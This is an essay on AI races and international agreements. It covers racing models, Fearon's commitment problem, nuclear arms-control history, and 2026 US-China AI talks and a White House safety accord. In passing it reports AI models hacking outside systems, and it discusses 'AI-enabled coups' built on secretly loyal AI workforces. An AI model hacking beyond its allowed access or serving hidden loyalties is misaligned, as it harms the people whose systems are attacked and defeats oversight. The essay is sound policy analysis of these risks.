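Several other findings concern racing regardless of what safety costs. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which each company devotes more of its resources to speed as more companies enter the race. Companies may keep racing even when they expect the result to be bad on balance, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. If one company credibly promises to be careful, the others slow down, which is a more hopeful result than Gan's. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

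Jensen and colleagues studied which developers should receive subsidies for computing power. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily low, because that developer can then be both ahead and safe. But subsidizing a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rivals often increases the risk.

These are reasons to worry about races, and some are reasons to want agreements, but they are not evidence that alignment research speeds races up. The same is true of Gan's comparison between 18 and 69 months, which holds the quality of safety methods constant. Anyone arguing that making safety easier to achieve is harmful has to rely on the parts of these models in which safety improves, and those results conflict.

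Much of the conflict between these results comes from how much restraint the rivals begin with. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states leave their most dangerous technology unused, so making it safer can remove a great deal of caution. The companies in Gan's model already put half of their computing power into the race, so they have less caution to lose. Gan's partial offset seems a better guide to the near future than a complete reversal, because companies showed so little restraint in 2026. The reversal becomes much more plausible if fear later holds companies back, as Trammell thought it might.

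All of these models treat disaster as unintended. Stafford and colleagues come closest to including deliberate harm, because a state in their model suffers when its rival wins. Once either state has mastered the technology, the danger of an accident disappears and one of them wins for certain. The other still loses e because its rival has won, so perfectly safe technology does not protect it from its rival.

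## What agreements would contain and when rivals would accept them

Rivals that still fear one another could agree not to attack each other, to keep AI away from people who would make no commitments, or to share its benefits so that losing the race matters less. Some of these agreements appeal mainly while AI is unreliable, but others become more valuable once it is reliable.

### Limits on attack and on coups

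A use agreement between states would mainly limit attacks. Two governments might promise not to break into each other's nuclear command systems or sabotage each other's power grids. Neither would have to give up any chips or stop training a model, so they would sacrifice little by agreeing. But either could easily break the promise, because both would still have the systems that could carry out an attack.

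Such a promise would be hard to check. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Miles Brundage doubts that visible signs alone could show whether a data centre's chips are doing civilian or military work. He suggests that countries account for their computing power instead. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so a country that showed how it had used most of its chips would leave little computing power unexplained ("dark compute"). That would help inspectors look for a large training run, but it would help less with a ban on attacks, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and a small unexplained amount might be enough to break into a network.

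Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, and both the economy and the armed forces depend on AI. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the two kinds apart would also see military weaknesses and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware or carry a watermark. States could then negotiate limits on particular weapons without opening everything else to inspection. But a government planning a surprise attack could use an unmarked civilian model, so the scheme would work better for weapons that armies field openly than for secret hacking.

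Rulers could also turn obedient AI against their own people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn of "AI-enabled coups", in which a head of state, a military officer or the leader of an AI project could build an AI workforce loyal only to him, perhaps in secret or with command of robots and drones. Such AI would be perfectly intent-aligned with its operator. An agreement against seizing power would therefore have to specify whom military and government AI obeys, and let people outside the ruler's circle examine it for hidden loyalties.

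Foreign rivals would struggle to do this, since few governments would let them inspect the systems that guard a president. A country's own courts, legislature and armed forces are more natural parties. Other states still have an interest in the result, because someone who seizes power may ignore agreements the previous government signed.

### Keeping powerful AI in few hands

Nonproliferation requires more of its parties. Those with the most capable AI have to guard model weights and control who buys advanced chips, and everyone else has to go without that AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from "rogue actors" while continuing to compete with one another economically and militarily. Rivals could agree on this without settling their other disputes. Fearon thinks the United States and China might cooperate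 to contain AI that helps people make chemical and biological weapons, much as the United States and the Soviet Union found a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But he expects containing AI to be harder, because wide scientific access to it probably brings enormous benefits and forbidden work is difficult to detect.

Progress in alignment would not remove this reason to cooperate, because a terrorist is more dangerous with AI that reliably follows instructions than with AI that doesn't.

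To enforce the rules, Brundage suggests selling next-generation chips only to buyers who meet agreed safety and security standards, and perhaps disabling the chips remotely if a buyer breaks them. Whoever controlled the chips would then have great power over everyone else. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that nonproliferation concentrates power and creates single points of failure, and that drastic measures of this kind could make matters much worse. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society to withstand misuse of AI.

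Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on one chokepoint. If a country keeps a dangerous model secret and somebody steals the weights, for example, the country has no protection left unless it has also improved its disease surveillance and computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments that neglect such work may be forced into nonproliferation anyway, at greater cost and with less effect.

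This is a strong argument against relying on nonproliferation alone. It is weaker against using nonproliferation to gain a few years to build other defences, since a leak in the fifth year does less harm than one in the first. The worry about power is harder to answer, because the few countries that keep the technology will have less and less reason to share it. Countries outside the group can see this, so they are likely to ask for something in return for staying out.

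### Sharing with the side that falls behind

Leading states could share with such countries the resources for building AI, such as chips and data, or they could share access to finished systems or the money those systems earn (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*). A country that expects a share of the benefits has less to fear from losing a race. If the offer is credible, the country may do better to accept it and cut its own investment in AI.

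But Dennis and colleagues note that sharing could make a race worse. Technology that helps a laggard catch up also improves its chance of winning, so it may compete when it would otherwise have given up. A leader could also attach harsh conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models, or withdraw the benefits once the recipient depends on them.

How much the recipient keeps after such a withdrawal depends on what it received. The leader can cut off access through its own servers within hours. The recipient keeps any money already paid but could lose future payments. Model weights and technical knowledge are almost impossible to take back. So the forms of sharing that are safest for the leader tend to give the recipient the least security.

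A share of the money also gives a country no say in how the leader uses its AI. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might offer competitors limited benefits to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. But a government worried about attack would probably also want a veto over certain uses of AI, or some means of resisting them.

Rivals already share some sensitive information. The United States gives other governments, including China, data from tracking objects in space so that satellites don't collide. That precedent is encouraging while AI is prone to accidents, because an accident could hurt both sides, as a collision does. It is weaker evidence that the United States would share something that helps only China.

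### Trading knowledge for restraint

In a more demanding bargain, the leader would share some of its knowledge with the laggard if the laggard gave up the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have renounced nuclear weapons to use nuclear energy.

In their model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI. Each discovery brings immediate benefits, and any of them could be the breakthrough that gives its owner a lasting advantage. Research also causes occasional accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

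The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for the research. There are also fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

This works only if the gap is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states accept when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing, because it has little to fear. High stakes help make the leader willing to share. When they reduce the harm each state would suffer from losing, cutting the laggard's to a quarter, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because a race no longer threatens it enough.

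Simply paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge works. If the leader pays but keeps its discoveries to itself, its lead grows each year until the laggard can no longer threaten to race and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing just before that point, so the leader plans to stop paying even sooner. The same reasoning applies at each earlier date, back to the start, so the two never sign. Sharing knowledge avoids this because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race.

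The bargain can also hold when monitoring is poor. If the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, the laggard may still decide that cheating isn't worth it, especially when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are damaging. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over something on a fixed schedule instead. This second arrangement may collapse if the leader goes a while without a discovery, because it may have nothing left to give and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

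Safer research makes some of these bargains harder to reach. When a laggard is far behind, the leader wants to keep it out mainly because its experiments might cause accidents. As accidents become less harmful, the two can avoid a race under fewer conditions. The laggard also has less reason to fear that secret research will go wrong.

A larger limitation is that the bargain covers only the period before the breakthrough. The leader keeps its last discovery, and the laggard suffers a loss in every period afterwards. Stafford and Trager leave out limits on what the winner may do with its new technology, so a laggard that feared attack would also need an agreement on how the technology could be used. Knowledge is also harder to divide in practice than in the model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even joint research on safety can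 advance a rival's capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the rival opportunities to do harm.

### How much is left to bargain over

A hypothetical example shows how progress in alignment could affect a deal. Suppose two rivals are racing for a prize worth 100. There is a 30% risk of a disaster in which both lose everything, and if they avoid it, the leader has a 70% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49 to the leader and 0.7 × 0.3 × 100 = 21 to the laggard, or 70 in all. If they agreed to proceed together more carefully, with a 5% risk, they would have an expected 95 to share. That is 25 more than they expect from racing, so many different splits would leave both better off.

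Now suppose alignment improves until racing also carries only a 5% risk. Racing is then worth 66.5 to the leader and 28.5 to the laggard, a total of 95, so a deal would add nothing. Even if careful cooperation could reduce the risk to 2%, a deal would add only 3 for the two to divide, and the cost of checking compliance might use that up.

But both rivals would now have controllable AI, and they might use it against each other. If racing leads to ruinous conflict 20% of the time, and a deal would prevent it, racing is worth only 53.2 to one rival and 22.8 to the other. A deal is again worth 95 in total, which is 19 more than racing is worth to both combined.

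| State of the technology | Racing: leader | Racing: laggard | Total under a deal | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is unreliable | 49 | 21 | 95 | 25 |
| AI is controllable, and the rivals will not fight | 66.5 | 28.5 | 95 | 0 |
| AI is controllable, and racing carries a 20% risk of ruinous conflict | 53.2 | 22.8 | 95 | 19 |

Alignment has removed one reason to bargain, and the danger of conflict gives the rivals another only if they recognize it. If only the laggard believes in the 20% risk, the leader still wants at least 66.5, which leaves just 5.7 to divide. If neither believes in it, they will see no point in a deal, even if the danger is real.

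The purpose of the deal also changes as AI becomes controllable. Rivals gain from slowing down while AI is unreliable, but later they gain from promising not to fight, and they could keep that promise while developing AI as fast as they liked. A government that joined negotiations only to prevent accidents might therefore leave just when an agreement on use became the more important part of the deal.

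### Promises that a winner would not keep

Even when there is plenty to divide, the laggard will accept a deal only if it believes it will receive its share. Suppose that, in the last row of the table, the leader offers the laggard 30 of the 95, to be handed over once the leader's AI has made it dominant. By then, the laggard could not stop the leader from keeping everything. The laggard foresees this, treats the offer as worthless and races for its 22.8.

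In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon calls this a commitment problem. He asks why rational states go to war when both lose something by fighting and could divide what they want peacefully. Sometimes they disagree about who would win. But they may fight even when they agree about that, because no authority can make them keep a bargain.

To illustrate his argument, suppose two states are dividing something that yields 1 a year. Each values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so having all of it forever is worth 10. War would cost each state 1, and the winner would take everything. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but from next year one of them would have an 80% chance.

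If the declining state fights now, it expects 5 − 1 = 4. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is everything at stake this year, which is worth 1. Next year a war would be worth only 2 − 1 = 1 to the declining state, so the rising state will offer it no more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The declining state attacks, although an equal division would have given each state 5 if they could have relied on it.

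In general, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, δ is how much next year counts compared with this year, and c is the damage war would do to the declining state. In the example, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01. Attack is more likely when the shift in power is larger and less likely when war would do more damage.

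The declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon also assumes that each state understands the other's motives perfectly, so leaders could not solve the problem by honestly explaining their intentions at a summit. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one state obtains it.

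A use agreement faces a further difficulty if striking first brings a large advantage. Let p_f be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and p_s its chance if it attacks second. With the costs of war to the two sides, c_A and c_B, measured as shares of whatever is in dispute, peaceful terms that both will keep exist only if

p_f − p_s < c_A + c_B

Suppose each side would lose 15% of the value of what is in dispute by going to war. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, the gap of 20 points is smaller than the combined losses of 30, and a stable division exists. If AI that could disable an enemy's networks widened the gap to 60 points, no division would be stable, because at least one side would always do better by attacking. Alignment could shrink the room for agreement here too, because unreliable AI makes war more dangerous for an attacker, whose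 own systems might do something disastrous. But Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often remove all room for agreement. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of striking first, they did not think it made a settlement impossible.

### Keeping the leader vulnerable

A rising state may be able to avoid an attack by giving away or limiting part of its new strength. Fearon gives the example of European powers that gained territory and accepted compensating gains by their rivals. An AI leader could similarly share knowledge, as Stafford and Trager propose, or let a rival build its own computing power.

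Such transfers can create their own commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more. A set of model weights could likewise give its recipient bargaining power out of proportion to its price. Fearon notes that this problem leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer sharply changes the balance of power. That favours handing over knowledge in small steps, provided no single discovery is decisive.

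Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence instead. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. They think the leading powers are already in this position. The threat of sabotage doesn't depend on fear of misaligned AI, since a rival would have even more reason to sabotage a project that was about to succeed. It could therefore support an agreement even after alignment had improved.

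This kind of support would be dangerous, though. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that AI projects may become so resistant to sabotage that only missiles could stop them. A rival would then have to choose between letting the project succeed and risking nuclear war. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, mentions that a state could reassure others by deliberately leaving its AI infrastructure open to attack. He admits this would be hard for the United States, where private companies own many different facilities and would have to accept being targets.

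### What a nuclear power could still refuse

The commitment problem is serious only if the winner can dominate the loser. In a 2025 chapter, Fearon argued that advanced AI is unlikely to give anyone that power over a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and the United States has not been able to force it to give them up. A much richer and more technically advanced America would face the same problem.

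To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously, through thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand. Even a perfect missile shield would not prevent retaliation, because an enemy could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. Fearon therefore sees little reason to panic about who gets the most advanced AI first. He worries more about individuals and small groups using AI to make weapons or spread distrust.

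If he is right, the loser keeps a way to enforce the most important terms of an agreement. In the earlier example, suppose nuclear weapons limited the rising state's future chance of winning to 55% instead of 80%. Waiting would then be worth up to 4.15 to the declining state, slightly more than the 4 it expects from attacking now. The two states could settle peacefully without trusting each other's promises.

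This protection is narrow, however. A nuclear threat is believable when a country's survival is at stake, but hardly anyone would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over an unpaid share of AI profits. Late in the race, nuclear powers may therefore find it easier to enforce a promise not to attack than a promise to share AI profits. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would not have this protection at all.

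Leaders may also disagree with Fearon. Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI affect stability more than its actual capabilities. A government might attack because it wrongly thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of its AI. Yet in Stafford and Trager's model, the leading country shares only if it has enough to lose from a race, so dismissing AI as unimportant could also make a bargain less likely. The most helpful belief may be that losing the race would badly hurt a country but not leave it helpless.

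### Before the winner is known

Rivals should arguably agree before they know who will win. A state that might lose has reason to want good terms for the loser, and neither side yet has the power to ignore the other. Similarly, people can buy fire insurance only while they don't know whether their house will burn down.

Unlike an insurer, though, a dominant state has no courts to make it keep its promises. It will be just as tempted to break a promise it made ten years earlier as one it made last week. Fearon describes how Russia might have wanted to promise before the First World War not to push too hard in the Balkans once its army had grown, so that Germany and Austria-Hungary would not attack first. He thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

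So an early agreement helps with the commitment problem only if it changes what the eventual winner is able to do. The rivals might install equipment that monitors how each uses its chips, spread control of essential supplies among several countries, or begin exchanging knowledge while each still needs something from the other. A leader can sincerely offer these measures while it is only slightly ahead, because it would not yet be giving up dominance it already had, as it would later.

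When it is unclear who will win, both rivals may also expect to. Suppose AI is still unreliable, as in the first row of the table, and each side thinks it has the 70% chance. Each then expects 49 from racing, so together they want at least 98, but a deal is worth only 95. If one of them is right, racing is really worth 49 to that side and 21 to the other, and a split of 60 and 35 would leave both better off. But no split can give both sides the 49 they expect. Something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. According to Fearon, Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' estimate without revealing how it planned to fight.

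Better information about who is ahead would help in that case, but it could also add risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that rivals may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may cut more corners if they learn they are close. In Stafford and Trager's example, the laggard accepts a bargain only after it has fallen somewhat behind. The best time to trade knowledge may therefore be after a leader has emerged but while rivals can still challenge its lead, and nobody can say in advance how long that period will last.

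The case for acting early is stronger for limits on using AI in coups. Before anyone has an AI workforce loyal only to them, legislators and officers of every party have reason to forbid such workforces, because any of them might become a victim. Once someone has one, a ban would need that person's consent.

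## What the record shows about reaching agreements early

Rivals who want to agree before anyone has won have to write rules for systems that nobody has built yet. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described this difficulty for technology in general. A young technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its harms to decide what to change. Once the harms are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with the motor car was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

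Collingridge advised people to prefer choices they can correct quickly and easily instead of trying to foresee everything. That advice works well for a company's own safety rules but less well for an agreement between rivals. Terms that are easy to revise are also easy to abandon, and a state that may lose the AI race wants terms that the winner cannot change.

A scientific panel set up by the United Nations faced the same dilemma in its first report on AI. As *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, policymakers need evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The panel also found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, their capacity would grow between 11-fold and 64-fold during two years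 of treaty negotiations.

Collingridge thought ignorance came first and entrenchment later, but with AI they seem to have come at the same time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors that its technology might threaten humanity's existence. People still don't know how bad the harms could be, yet enormous sums of money already depend on continuing to develop AI.

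### Inspectors first or disarmament first

The physicist Niels Bohr tried to get an agreement on nuclear weapons before any country had built them. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project, because he thought trust would be much harder to build once the bomb existed. They refused, and Churchill suspected Bohr of being a security risk. Stalin's spies were already reporting on the project, so the Western allies lost some goodwill through the secrecy without hiding the project from the Soviet Union.

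By the summer of 1946 the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs and had about nine more. The Soviet Union had none but was working to build one. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect and license the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once this system was working.

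Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons, and would destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. They would work out the controls afterwards, and the great powers would keep their vetoes.

Under either plan, the side that went first would have been exposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to let foreigners into its mines and laboratories, and probably to give up its own project, while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. The United States would still have known how to make more, which the Soviet Union had good reason to worry about. Both sides therefore faced the commitment problem described in the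 previous section.

In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet participation. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared plants, which American officials thought a cheating country could evade. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

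In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this episode for its lessons about AI. They found that radical schemes for international control of a frightening technology can win broad support, but that much of the support may be shallow or cynical. Some American backers of the plan expected the Soviet Union to refuse it and take the blame. Zaidi and Dafoe also think secrecy probably did harm. Scientists had great influence but needed political skill to use it. Governments improvised more than they followed a strategy.

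The warning about shallow support applies to 2026. A government can publicly endorse an ambitious agreement because it is confident its rival will refuse. A better sign of sincerity is a small step that would require the government to give something up if the rival accepted.

The Baruch Plan is a poor test of whether early agreements work, though, because one side already had nuclear weapons when it was proposed. Bohr's proposal would have been a better test, but nobody tried it. The episode also can't show what happens when a weapon becomes controllable, because atomic bombs were controllable from the start and no government was holding back for fear of losing control of them. It does show how much each side's preferred order depends on its position. The side with the weapon wanted checks in place first, and the side without it wanted the weapon eliminated first. An AI leader and a laggard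 would probably divide in the same way over chips, inspections and model weights.

### A treaty after five countries had tested

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, nearly 23 years after the first nuclear explosion. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had followed the United States in testing bombs. The treaty let these five keep their weapons and defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other country that joined had to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

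In return, the countries without weapons received a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The five also promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. A country's most valuable gain may have been the assurance that its neighbours were giving up the bomb too and that inspectors would check.

Several of these countries had also wanted a binding promise that nobody would attack them with nuclear weapons, but the treaty doesn't contain one. It limited the spread of nuclear weapons without limiting their use. The promise to negotiate did little at first to limit the power of the countries that had them, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s.

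The Non-Proliferation Treaty still did a lot to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, though alliances also helped, since countries under American or Soviet protection had less need for their own weapons. The worst failure of inspection was in Iraq, which belonged to the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. They discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors trying to count AI chips would face the same problem with undeclared data centres.

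So agreement was still possible after the delay, but the delay affected who gained from it. By 1968 people understood nuclear materials well enough to write workable rules for inspectors. The countries with weapons were also powerful enough to keep the rules from applying equally to them. If AI followed the same course, a late nonproliferation agreement could still be useful, but a country hoping for a share of power would be worse off if it waited.

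### September: a dialogue and a channel for incidents

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes those talks as setting up a forum for discussion rather than reaching agreements. That November, however, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a long gap, the two governments agreed to talk about AI again when Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

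Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, the seventh of which covers AI. The countries would establish a dialogue on its risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, is nearly the same but calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

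None of this limits the use of AI, its spread, anybody's power or the speed of development. There is also little to verify, because nobody has promised to refrain from anything. According to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", and his trade representative reported no specific new developments on AI. Trump's reason, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), was that the United States might lose its lead if it added new guardrails.

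The channel could still prevent a war by giving a government a quick way to explain that its AI had caused damage by accident. The victim would find that hard to confirm, as in the earlier case of the military agency, so a call would be much more useful if the caller handed over evidence, such as logs of what the model did. With better alignment, governments would have fewer accidents to report through the channel, and "our AI did it" would be a less believable excuse.

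How the channel will work is still vague. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would answer an alert or what would happen next.

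Defenders make a modest case for the talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups, which might stop disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before something goes wrong. This also partly answers Collingridge, because officials who don't yet know what rules to write can at least arrange to learn about failures together without settling who will lead.

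### The White House Accord

Four days after the state visit ended, Trump and the heads of American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and sets out four layers of control for any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

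1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, during training and after release, including the risk that it helps with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

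The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although it does not rule out later laws.

Most of this is an agreement to do safety work, including work on alignment, and it hardly covers what companies do with AI that obeys them. Under the first layer, companies should ensure that their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". The two developers in the opening case could therefore comply with the accord and still deliberately break into each other's networks. The accord does not limit who may have powerful AI or give outsiders a say over it. It also sets no limit on speed, as Gan's model of the accord assumes.

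Verification is the agreement's strongest part, but the reports go mainly to each company's own board. Unless someone publishes them, rival companies can't use them to check whether a competitor is keeping its word. Chinese companies, none of which signed, are even less able to check.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised it as tremendous self-policing. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start". Basu sees the accord as formalising self-regulation, which became the government's response to an alarming series of safety failures. This approach fits an executive order from June. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to some models before release, but rules out compulsory licences.

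Basu mentions a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A second team would not have helped if the same executives had ignored it too. A board committee that heard directly from that team and the auditors might have helped, if its members had been willing to delay a profitable product.

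A moral promise also depends on the people who made it. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, but by late November he was no longer its chief executive. His successor may well keep the promise but isn't legally required to.

### November: human control of major military action

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue next to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

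Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a gathering of Asian and Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain the technology. These positions are compatible, since a deal between two governments isn't a global rule, but they leave little room for anything binding.

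Bessent described the most specific term the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He counted this among the trip's main achievements and said competition over AI would not affect it.

The Chinese account is less definite. In Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate more, prevent risks from AI and always keep it under human control. Xinhua presents this as his own call, not as a joint promise by the two leaders. If the countries later disagreed about what they had accepted, they would be comparing a television interview with one leader's general appeal.

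The understanding is the closest thing to a use agreement in the three deals, but it is narrow. It would forbid a military AI from starting a war by itself, but a general could still order an AI to disable the other country's power grid, because a human would then be involved. It also doesn't seem to cover smaller operations, and many cyberattacks wouldn't count as "major" in any sensible meaning of the word. Bessent complained in the same interview that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks.

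The arrangement would also be hard to verify. Nobody can tell from a missile's path whether a person approved its launch. Even an honest government could reduce the human role to a tired officer pressing "approve" on a list drawn up by an AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

Both governments probably gave up very little. Leaders rarely want a machine to start a war without their approval, least of all one that might misinterpret its instructions. The understanding will become more demanding if AI becomes reliable, because an army that waits for a human could then lose the few minutes that decide a battle. It is therefore a small, real example of what supporters of reaching agreements first have in mind, a promise made while it requires little of either side. If the two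 armed forces still keep people involved once they trust their AI, that will be much better evidence for early agreements than the signing was.

The United States has been less willing to accept limits set by its own suppliers. Tanner and colleagues report that the president told agencies in a June memorandum to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. So a company that tried to include a use agreement in its terms of sale could lose the government as a customer.

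### Who may have the technology

The United States does limit the spread of AI, but unilaterally. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, its Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese officials were also discussing limits, in their case on foreign access to China's most capable models.

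These measures lack the bargain that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty acceptable. Countries without nuclear weapons received technology and a promise, however weak, that the weapon states would negotiate. American chip controls offer China nothing for staying behind, and China has responded by building its own supply. Bessent noted that China was ordering few H200s because of this, though he thought its chipmakers were many years behind. If he is right, the controls may gain the United States several years.

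The controls also make the other agreements more fragile. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected them to test the improved relations between the two countries, along with an unfinished tariff deal.

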